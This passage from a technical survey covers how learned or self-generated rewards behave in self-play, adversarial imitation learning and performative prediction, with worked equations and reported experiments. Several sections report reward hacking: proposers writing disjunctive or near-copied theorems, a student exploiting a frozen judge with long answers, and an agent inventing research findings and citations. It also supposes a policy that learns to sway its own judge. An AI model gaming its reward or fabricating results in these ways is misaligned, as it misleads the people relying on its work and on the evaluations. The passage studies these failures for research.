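That may be true, but Rad and colleagues' J measures how well a reward separates right *answers* from wrong ones, while Pu and colleagues' J measures how well a gate separates valid *tasks* from invalid ones. The solver in the leak experiment was rewarded for agreeing with itself, and that reward can have a negative J on any question where the majority answer is wrong. In the earlier example, where six of ten answers share an error, a majority vote accepts none of the correct answers and six of the seven wrong ones, so J is −0.86. Rad and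 colleagues' theory predicts that training on such questions will do harm even without feedback. To isolate the effect of feedback, someone would have to save the tasks from a leaky run and train a fresh solver on them as a fixed list.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

The gate filters tasks by running programs, so it is itself a source of ground truth. It ensures that each admitted task has a stable answer, though it doesn't give that answer to the solver. The experiment therefore compares two places where ground truth can enter the loop, rather than comparing ground truth with filtering.

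Removing the gate also damages the grounded reward, because a program that crashes has no correct output to compare an answer with, and one with random output has several. A better reward could partly replace the gate by giving zero to every answer on such a task, which would affect the solver in almost the same way as excluding the task.

Pu and colleagues' claim that a strict gate is sufficient for stability is also too broad. They tested the gate with three of the four possible reward combinations, for up to 700 steps. A gate that only checked whether a problem had a definite answer would presumably have admitted nearly all of DAPO, the dataset on which Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed.

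Still, the practical advice seems sound for code. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave Absolute Zero's proposer a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate, like R-Zero's, and final accuracy fell by only 2%. With Python checking the tasks, the exact shape of the difficulty reward made little difference.

But a strict gate doesn't sustain the supply of useful tasks. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictest run, fewer than 1% of proposals entered training. They attribute this to the requirement that tasks match the solver's ability, not to the validity check. Loosening the gate didn't help, because more tasks entered only after training had collapsed.

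### Gates for tasks that a program can't run

Most questions in ordinary language have no equivalent of a Python interpreter to check them. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out that there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's when both come from the same model. Some systems therefore use a language model to decide what to accept, and these checks vary greatly in strictness.

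The filter in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) looks for corrupted text, missing answers and unsuitable types of question. Its prompt tells the model not to solve the problem and to accept the question when in doubt, so the marble question would probably pass. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a more demanding check. Its validator scores questions from 1 to 10 and should give ambiguous or incomplete ones no more than 7. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) makes unanswerable questions less likely by restricting the proposer to questions built from chains of linked facts in a database.

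R-Quest, the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Questioning the Questions*, trains the solver itself to recognise invalid questions. GPT-5.6 Sol first labels questions from R-Zero runs, and the solver learns to answer the valid ones and reply "INVALID" to the rest. During self-play, the solver considers each new question nine times. If u is the share of "INVALID" replies, the proposer earns

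½ − u if u is above ½, and otherwise min(s, 1 − s)

where s is the share of the solver's answers that agree in a fresh set of attempts. The marble question can therefore earn a negative reward instead of the maximum. The proposer also earns nothing for an otherwise acceptable question if a frozen copy of the base model finds that it repeats any of eight others from the same batch.

After ten rounds, R-Quest averaged 51.9% on the mathematics tests, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6%, well below the untrained model. R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds when run without the validity check, but removing the repetition check instead led to a gentler decline that left it above the untrained model. In this system, at least, invalid questions did more lasting damage than repeated ones.

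The gate rejects many valid questions along with the invalid ones. On 297 test questions, the solver from the tenth round rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions) was only 72.9%, so it must have accepted only about 59% of the valid ones. Losing some valid questions is tolerable if the proposer can keep writing more, although the losses may be mainly among the hardest.

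R-Quest also relies on outside judgement. In each round, a tenth of the solver's training data comes from the set that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled, which acts as an anchor. The same model rated 94.5% to 97.5% of R-Quest's questions valid from the fourth round on. Those figures partly measure how well the solver learned GPT-5.6 Sol's standards. The mathematics tests have their own answer keys, so their scores don't depend on that model's judgement.

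### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A task can pass a perfect validity check and still not be worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the solver works on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem it hasn't solved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one for it to practise on.

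A third role, the Guide, scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement. The proposer's reward is

R = (1 − s) × Guide score

where s is the solver's success rate. The first factor becomes zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. All three roles start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the Guide stays frozen during self-play.

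Without the Guide's score, the proposer learned to write long statements of the form "A or B or C". The share of its theorems with this form rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the target theorems. Such statements are true if any one part is true, and the solver presumably found them difficult because it had to work out which part to prove. Lean could verify every proof, but these theorems didn't help the solver prove more of the targets. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as simple as the targets over some 200 rounds, so the proposer didn't find an obvious way to exploit this frozen judge.

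The Guide's effect on the final result was small. Bailey and colleagues extrapolated the training curves and estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, though these estimates vary by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem seems to have mattered more, since a version with neither the unsolved theorem nor the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also helped make the Guide effective by inspecting the problems from a long trial run and revising its instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

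*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the language model's opinion of a task with an estimate of how the task would affect the solver. It calculates how training on a new task would change the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer when that change points in the same direction as the change from training on a set of reference problems. In coding self-play, this beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by an average of 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics, over three runs of each.

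In Lean, the proposer could see the reference theorem in its prompt and learned to copy it. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept that share below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. This version needed 93 iterations to solve as many theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150. By iteration 150 it had solved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, so the benefit was mostly in speed. The comparison rests on one run of each.

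## What did adversarial imitation learning show about rewards that move with the agent?

Robotics researchers trained agents against changing judges years before language models were good enough to judge them. In imitation learning, an agent has recordings of an expert, such as the movements of a walking robot, but receives no reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each situation. It often fails because small mistakes lead the agent into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes.

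*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a model called a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. This is a retraining loop because the agent supplies half of the discriminator's training data. The other half comes from the expert and never changes.

### A judge that compares frequencies

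Let ρ_π(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in situation s, and ρ_E(s, a) the same share for the expert. D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert produced the pair. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the agent did, so their formulas have D and 1 − D the other way round.) The discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity and the agent tries to minimise it:

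E_E[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The first average is over the expert's behaviour and the second over the agent's. H(π) measures the randomness of the agent's choices, and its weight λ was zero in all but one of the tasks.

For a single pair (s, a), the discriminator's part of this is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). The derivative is zero when ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator is

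D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

The agent's reward is −log(1 − D). Suppose a robot agent spends 10% of its time in a long stride and the expert it imitates spends 30%. D* is then 0.75, and the stride earns 1.39. If the agent increases its share to 90%, D* drops to 0.25 and the same stride earns 0.29. The reward depends on how often the agent does something compared with the expert, and does not separately measure whether doing it is a good idea.

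If the agent matches the expert exactly, D* is one half everywhere and every action earns log 2, or about 0.69, so the reward does not distinguish between actions. Training is meant to end here, but a discriminator from a perfectly successful run is therefore useless as a measure of quality.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few recordings. On the hardest task, in which a humanoid had to learn to walk, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%.

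### When the discriminator is too good, or good at the wrong thing

Early in training, the agent's behaviour is so unlike the expert's that a discriminator can reject all of it. If the discriminator gives a clumsy attempt a score D of 0.001 and a hopeless one 0.0001, the rewards are 0.0010 and 0.0001, and the agent learns almost nothing from so small a difference. Using log D as the reward would give −6.9 and −9.2, which separates the two attempts clearly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences, but it enlarges the judge's noise by the same factor.

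A discriminator can also tell the expert from the agent by features that are irrelevant to the task. If all the expert's videos show a blue mat and all the agent's show a grey one, the colour of the mat identifies the expert perfectly. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) explains why this problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first, both skill and irrelevant features distinguish the expert from the agent. As the agent becomes nearly as skilled as the expert, the difference in skill disappears, so the discriminator relies more on the irrelevant features. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the agent may then settle into behaviour that is meaningless for the task.

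With language models, style is the equivalent of the mat. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that labelling all expert text "good" and all agent text "bad" teaches a judge to recognise the writer instead of the quality of the reasoning. To prevent this, it puts agent text in both classes. It labels agent solutions that reach the expert's answer "good" and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors "bad".

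### Rewards that pay by the step

In many tasks an episode can end early, for example when a robot falls over, and the agent receives no reward afterwards. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the sign of the reward then matters. A reward of −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every extra step raises the total, while log D is always negative, so every extra step lowers it.

If D is 0.2 whatever the agent does, the reward −log(1 − D) gives a total of 22 for an episode of 100 steps and 2 for one of 10 steps. With log D, the totals are −161 and −16, so the agent scores higher by falling over at once and ending the episode. Even under perfect imitation, where D is 0.5, −log(1 − D) gives a constant 0.69 per step, which would give the agent a reason to keep going for longer than the expert.

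*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* adds an artificial state after the end of every episode and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it, so stopping when the expert would stop is no longer worth zero by default. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends rewards that can be positive or negative. One such reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is zero when D is one half.

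### Why the two can circle for ever

The agent and discriminator may also keep changing in response to each other without converging. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) use a nearly minimal example to show this problem in generative adversarial networks, the image-generating systems from which Ho and Ermon took the idea of a discriminator.

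The agent's behaviour is a single number θ, and the expert's is always 0. The judge gives any behaviour x the score ψx, so it also has one number to learn. The agent moves θ in whichever direction scores higher, and the judge changes ψ to lower the agent's score relative to the expert's:

dθ/dt = kψ

dψ/dt = −kθ

Here k is a positive number that depends on the loss, and ψ has the opposite sign from the one in the paper. If θ is 1, the judge makes ψ negative, which drives the agent towards 0. But ψ keeps falling as long as θ is positive, so it is most negative when the agent reaches 0. The agent therefore overshoots, and the same thing happens in reverse from the negative side.

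The squared distance from the solution never changes:

d/dt(θ² + ψ²) = 2θ(kψ) + 2ψ(−kθ) = 0

The pair therefore moves in a circle. But real training takes steps of some finite size h, and if both sides update at once, each step multiplies their squared distance from the centre by about 1 + h²k², so they spiral outwards however small the steps are. If they take turns, they stay in a steady cycle. Using different learning rates for the two didn't help in this example.

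The judge has no reason to stop. When θ is 0, all values of ψ separate the agent from the expert equally badly, so nothing pushes ψ to 0. A gradient penalty provides that push by charging the judge for having a steep slope. With a penalty of (γ/2)ψ², the judge's equation becomes

dψ/dt = −kθ − γψ

and the squared distance now changes at a rate of −2γψ², so it shrinks whenever ψ isn't zero. At γ = 2k, the circling disappears altogether. A much larger penalty makes progress slow, because the judge's slope is then too shallow to guide the agent.

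The table follows both versions for five simultaneous steps, with hk = 0.5 and hγ either 0 or 1.

| Step | Agent, no penalty | Judge, no penalty | Agent, with penalty | Judge, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.38 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| 4 | −0.44 | −1.50 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −1.19 | −1.28 | 0.19 | −0.16 |

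Mescheder and colleagues prove that a similar penalty, on the judge's slope at the real examples, makes much larger systems converge too. The proof assumes that training starts close enough to the solution and that the generator can reproduce the real data. In their image experiments, training without the penalty soon produced only a few kinds of picture, while training with it stayed stable.

### Half a million agents

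By 2021, researchers had proposed many stabilisers but had rarely compared them under the same conditions. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. They tested seven ways of restraining the discriminator.

Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer of the discriminator responds to changes in its input, worked best overall. The gradient penalty did almost as well, but so did dropout and weight decay, two common ways to prevent overfitting that the researchers hadn't seen anyone use this way. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any restraint on the discriminator. Earlier papers had often tested only on easy tasks, which may be why they disagreed about what was necessary.

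Without regularization inside the network, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. It also did better when it trained on a large store of the agent's past behaviour instead of only its latest behaviour. Starting the agent from behavioural cloning helped very little, because an untrained discriminator quickly undid the good start.

The study also confirmed the problem with the sign of the reward. On tasks where better agents have longer episodes, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives, but its advantage vanished once the researchers added the artificial end state. This showed that much of the apparent imitation came from rewarding the agent for staying upright.

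Most experiments in the field used recordings of another trained agent as the expert, but the best settings for those recordings were not the best for recordings of people. With human data, the discriminator needed to be smaller and more constrained, and a different reward formula worked best. The human results cover only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so they are better evidence of the danger of relying on artificial experts than of which settings to use.

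### Discriminators for language models

The same design has since been used to train a language model on another model's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat as the expert data. They train a discriminator with the standard reward-model loss to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student model's, then train the student with GRPO, using the score as its reward. They call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

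GPT-4o rated the results on a scale where 50 means equal to its own reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score rose from 50.0 to 52.1. A student that only copied the answers scored 50.6, and GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. People also preferred the GAD students in most comparisons.

To test whether the discriminator had to keep changing, Ye and colleagues trained one for two epochs on the answers of a student that had already copied GPT-5-Chat, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept being updated, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The formula for D* predicts this, because when the student starts writing very long answers, they enter the discriminator's data as examples of the student, and length no longer raises the reward.

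The updated judge didn't entirely stop answers from getting longer. The 7-billion-parameter student's answers on the main test set grew from 345 tokens to 414 on average, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. The researchers selected checkpoints partly for acceptable answer length, so the reported figures may understate the growth.

Both the student and the discriminator needed some training before adversarial training began. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method and 49.7 if it didn't first learn to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers. If it had learned to copy them but the discriminator started untrained, it scored 49.0, slightly worse than with copying alone (49.2). Orsini and colleagues saw much the same with robots, where a good agent lost its skill when trained with an untrained discriminator.

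### Judges that forget

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score for this kind of discriminator is

r*(x, y) = log[τ(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x)

where τ is the teacher's probability of giving answer y, q is the probability of y among the student answers that the judge trains on, and c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. It is the same comparison of frequencies as before.

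Under this formula, even a perfect judge can reward the student for returning to a bad answer it has nearly dropped. Suppose the teacher gives a certain bad answer 1% of the time. The answer scores −3.9 when the student gives it 50% of the time, but +2.3 when the student gives it only 0.1% of the time. An imperfect judge may also become worse at recognising the bad answer, because it now rarely sees it.

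Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator training batch with the student's earlier answers. If the bad answer makes up 20% of those, q is about 10% and the score is −2.3 instead of +2.3. The student still trains only on new answers.

Adding a store of the student's recent answers beat ordinary GAD by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and on which of three language models did the rating. The discriminator also became steadier. In one run, its accuracy on the student's latest answers fell below chance once, compared with six times under ordinary GAD. However, the store holds only the most recent 16 steps in a phase of 748, so it can smooth short swings but can't expose the discriminator to a habit from much earlier in training. Under ordinary GAD, the discriminator's accuracy averaged 89%, so these students were far from the equilibrium, where it would be 50%.

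### Learning from reference answers alone

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, asked whether a discriminator could replace an answer key. The discriminator, or judge, receives a problem and a final answer but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. That probability is the agent's only reward. The table shows accuracy on new problems, using the largest judge reported for each task.

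| Task | Copying reference answers | Reward from an answer checker | Reward from the updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

The judge did about as well as the checker on the first two tasks, with differences within the margin of error. It also trained for longer, so these results aren't evidence that it is the better reward. On chemical formulas, the judge clearly beat the checker but did worse than copying the answers. It may have beaten the checker because a checker gives no guidance when every attempt in a group is wrong.

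In multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, as the theory predicts, but its scores still carried some information because they tracked how wrong an answer was. Its accuracy stayed higher in the code puzzles, possibly because a puzzle has several correct solutions and the agent's solution needn't look like the reference.

Larger judges did better in Bou and colleagues' experiments, whereas a larger discriminator did not help in Ye and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Bou and colleagues stop updating the judge whenever its recent accuracy gets too high, which lets them use a capable judge without it overpowering the agent.

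They also compared an updated judge with a frozen one on writing research-paper abstracts. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the agent's prompt didn't mention this. The frozen judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had knowledge of the subject and a real abstract beside each generated one. Its reward rose steadily while the agent converged on one theme, and 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With an updated Qwen3-14B judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed varied. This comparison is less controlled than Ye and colleagues', because the two judges were different models with different scoring rules and only one had trained on the reference set.

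In a final experiment, the agent wrote abstracts for grant proposals from the title alone. The judge's accuracy repeatedly fell when the agent found something that fooled it, then recovered, similar to the cycles in the one-parameter example. Bou and colleagues reduced these swings by replaying old abstracts and by scoring with a slowly moving average of the judge's weights. When people with biomedical backgrounds were asked which of two abstracts was generated, they mistakenly picked the real one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before the agent was trained.

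But the agent had no research to describe, and its later abstracts included invented preliminary findings. Real abstracts contain such findings, so this reward encourages the agent to invent them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator with a reward for verified correctness, which offers some protection where a program can check the answer. It wouldn't have helped here, because no program can check a grant abstract.

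### What carries over to other language-model judges

Both language-model comparisons favour updating the judge over freezing it, as *Cooper* did with mathematics. The practical lessons also seem likely to transfer: a judge shouldn't learn much faster than the agent can adapt, it should keep training on old failures, and a rise in its score may only reflect a shortcut.

The precedent is much weaker for a model that rewards itself, because a self-consistency reward rises as the agent gives an answer more often, while the reward in adversarial imitation falls. In the earlier example, a model gave a shared error 60% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. If an expert gave the error 1% of the time and the correct answer 98% of the time, the discriminator's ideal scores, leaving out the constant, would be −4.1 for the error and +1.2 for the correct answer. The self-consistency reward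 would be 0.6 for the error and 0.3 for the correct answer.

In the one-parameter example, if the judge instead learns to favour whatever the agent already does, its equation becomes dψ/dt = +kθ, and the agent moves exponentially away from the expert instead of circling it. The gradient penalty can slow this growth, but no penalty strength can stop it. With k = 0.5 and γ = 1, the growth rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. Methods that stop cycling therefore won't necessarily stop self-confirmation.

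The first term of the discriminator's objective, E_E[log D], keeps it tied to a fixed set of expert data. That term remains even when the agent and discriminator share weights. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), for example, trains a reasoning model and its critic jointly against fixed expert answers, and Bou and colleagues note that it uses a single model for both. By contrast, Yuan, Pang and colleagues used human grades only before the first round of training their self-rewarding model, and the model itself made every later comparison.

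Expert data also limit what an agent can learn. A discriminator penalises any difference from the expert that it can detect, even an improvement. Training it requires examples from someone who can already do the task, and developers often turn to self-rewarding because they have no such examples.

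## When does a reward that depends on the agent settle, and is the resting point good?

Retraining a judge on the agent's answers can carry some of its bias from one round to the next. Suppose the judge overrates a bad habit by b_t points in round t. If a share k of that bias survives retraining and each round adds a constant amount c, then

b_{t+1} = k · b_t + c

Each round multiplies the bias's distance from c/(1 − k) by k, so the bias settles at that value if k is between 0 and 1 and grows without limit if k is above 1. The table starts from zero bias, with c = 0.1.

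| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 5.73 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 1.00 | No limit |

After five rounds, the loop that will settle still looks much like the one that won't. A loop can also settle and still leave the judge badly wrong. At k = 0.9, the bias settles at ten times the amount each round adds. If retraining overcorrects, k is negative, and the bias alternates above and below its resting point, settling only if k is above −1.

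### Retraining until nothing changes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The same mathematics applies to a judge if we treat the agent as part of the judge's surroundings. Let D(φ) be the data that judge φ receives after an agent has trained against it, and let ℓ(z; φ) be the judge's error on example z. Retraining then chooses

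φ_{t+1} = the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; φ) over D(φ_t)

A judge φ_S is *performatively stable* if retraining it on its own data leaves it unchanged:

φ_S = the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; φ) over D(φ_S)

A judge φ_O is *performatively optimal* if no other judge would make smaller errors on the data that it would itself bring about:

φ_O = the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; φ) over D(φ)

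In the first definition the data stay fixed while we compare judges. In the second, the data change with the judge.

The main theorem needs a limit on how strongly the data react. The data have *sensitivity* ε if, for any two judges,

W(D(φ), D(φ′)) ≤ ε · ‖φ − φ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If G(φ) is the judge that results from retraining on D(φ), the theorem states that

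‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εB/m) · ‖φ − φ′‖

B and m describe the judge's loss. (Perdomo and colleagues call them β and γ, but β is already the weight of the KL penalty here.) If two judges differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most Bεd, which moves its minimum by at most Bεd/m. So εB/m acts as k in the opening formula. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable judge from any starting point.

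- **ε** depends mainly on the agent. It is large if a small change in the judge's scores causes a large change in the agent's answers.
- **B** is a property of the judge's loss. It is large if a small change in an example, or in the judge's parameters, can sharply change the direction of the judge's training.
- **m** is also a property of the judge's loss, and measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. A small m means that many different judges fit the data almost equally well, so a slight change in the data can select a very different one. Penalising large weights increases m.

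The KL penalty affects ε. The best policy under a KL weight of β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. Suppose two answers are equally likely and the judge raises the score of one by 0.1. That answer's share rises to 52.5% if β is 1, 73% if β is 0.1 and 99.995% if β is 0.01. With a weak penalty, a small change in the judge's scores can therefore greatly change the training data the agent produces.

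Convergence can also take longer than most experiments last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses four rounds, which would remove only about a third of the initial distance from the stable point if k were 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. One of their examples has no stable point. To restate it for a judge, suppose the judge estimates how often answers with citations are correct. If the estimate is one half or more, the agent adds invented citations to every answer, and all of these answers are wrong. If the estimate is below one half, the agent cites only when it is certain, and all the answers with citations are right. With retraining, the estimate therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

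### Stable, optimal and good

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The forecaster sees a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Retraining gives θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t, which is the opening formula, so the stable value is μ/(1 − ε), whereas the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

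When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and x = +1, the stable forecast is 77%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is 90%, but the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Although the optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads, its average squared error is slightly lower (0.170 compared with 0.179) because it makes the coin more predictable.

A second theorem limits how far apart the two solutions can be:

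‖φ_O − φ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/m

where L measures how much the judge's error can vary between similar examples. With a small ε, a stable judge is therefore nearly optimal. But both terms refer to the judge's error, and neither says anything about how good the agent's answers are.

Suppose plain answers deserve 5 points and detailed ones deserve 8, but the judge gives them 5 and 3. The agent learns to write only plain answers. Every new label gives these answers 5 points, as the judge already does, so retraining changes nothing. The judge is stable and scores every answer it receives correctly, but the agent never writes the better, detailed answers.

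Later papers weaken the conditions for stability. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks better because very different weights can produce the same scores. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any online learning method with low regret leads to stability, even without the contraction condition. Low regret means that, in hindsight, no single fixed model would have done much better on average. In the citation example, a judge that takes ever smaller steps ends up hovering around one half, and no fixed estimate would have had a noticeably lower average error.

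In that case, the stable result is a random mixture of all the judges along the way. Finding such a mixture can also take many rounds. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the number of models that the earlier method has to deploy grows as a power of the precision required, which is a serious burden if each deployment means training another agent.

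In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers models that strongly influence their data. He assumes that what they predict has at least a small component that doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item, and argues that retraining moves the model towards this component even when the model's influence is far larger. In the coin example, that component is μ. A reward for agreeing with oneself has no such component in its labels, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

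### When the policy changes its own environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) applies the same ideas to an agent whose policy π changes both its reward, r_π, and the way its actions lead from one situation to the next, P_π. A policy is stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces. It is optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is judged in the environment it would itself produce.

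Their simplest example has one situation and two actions. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, the rewards are

r(a) = ½ − εθ and r(b) = ½ + εθ

The reward for action b is never lower than the reward for action a, so an agent that ignores its own influence ends up always choosing b. Then θ is 0 and the agent earns ½. If it chose action a 25% of the time, it would earn ½ + ε/8 on average, because taking a raises the reward for b. The stable policy therefore earns less than the optimal one.

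When a language model supplies the reward, though, a higher score isn't necessarily better. Action a could be a type of answer that trains the judge to score b generously. A "performatively optimal" agent would then have learned to influence its judge.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated training converges to a stable policy if a regularisation term is strong enough. The term is a quadratic penalty on how often the agent visits each combination of situation and action, and its weight λ has to satisfy

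λ > 12S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

S is the number of situations, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the reward and of the transitions between situations, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With 100 situations, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, λ would have to exceed 2.4 million. A penalty of that size would overwhelm any ordinary reward. The theorem's condition is sufficient, so training may well converge with a much smaller λ, but the formula gives little help in choosing one.

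*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes the assumption about the reward and lets the agent draw a policy at random from a mixture for each rollout. Mandal proves that an online algorithm can always reach *local* stability, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The local test averages possible improvements over the situations that the current policies reach. *Global* stability is harder to reach because it also counts situations that only another policy would reach. An agent that always abandons a repair at the first error message could pass the local test even if persisting would bring more reward ten steps later.

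Mandal gives an example in which one mixture is perfectly stable by the local test, but every mixture fails the global test by a fixed margin. He also proves that under his feedback protocol, no algorithm can guarantee a global gap smaller than about γε_P/(1 − γ), however long it trains, where ε_P limits how far the policy can change the transitions. A language model that writes a single answer to each prompt on a fixed list can't change the transitions, so this lower bound is zero even if the judge's scores change abruptly. The bound can be above zero for agents that browse websites or share a workspace with other agents, because their actions can change the transitions.

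*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work in this field for accepting stable but suboptimal policies, and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Mandal notes that methods with this aim need extra regularity conditions. With a learned judge, the optimal policy would be a doubtful aim unless the labels came from outside the loop.

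### Why one side should change slowly

If the agent and judge both change quickly, each is always responding to an out-of-date version of the other. Suppose every update to the agent moves the judge's ideal parameters by a distance d, and the judge then closes a share a of the gap. The remaining gap settles at

d(1 − a)/a

Suppose each step by the agent shifts the judge's training target by d, and the judge then closes a tenth of the gap to that target. The gap settles at 9d. Making the agent's steps ten times smaller makes d, and therefore the gap, ten times smaller. If the agent is slow enough, the judge is almost fully trained at every moment, and we can analyse the pair as if only the agent were changing.

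Hong, Wai and colleagues (2020), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, prove convergence for problems in which an outer optimiser depends on the solution to an inner one, as an agent depends on a trained judge. Their algorithm takes larger steps on the inner problem than on the outer one. In one application, the inner problem trains a critic, a network that predicts an agent's future rewards. After K steps, the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy is at most of order K^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The reward is fixed in that application and only the critic's predictions change, so the result doesn't show that an agent with a changing judge will find the best policy.

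The proof also requires the inner problem to have a single best solution for each version of the agent. In the circling example from adversarial imitation learning, the judge has no such solution, which is why giving the two sides different learning rates didn't help.

Developers can slow down either the agent or the judge. When ordinary RLHF is done in rounds, the agent trains fully against a judge that is fixed for the whole round, so the judge learns more slowly. The discriminators in Orsini and colleagues' robot experiments also worked best with low learning rates when nothing else constrained them.

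In practice, the two learning rates are often close. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in a game where one answers first, the other responds, and frozen models supply the score. The second copy's learning rate is only 2.5 times the first's.

### A bad resting point with correct labels

Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the reward model as the follower. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists an earlier method with the same order, STA-RLHF. The leader's full objective is

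F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

where J is the usual average reward minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) is the reward model after it has fully trained on the policy's answers. The chain rule gives

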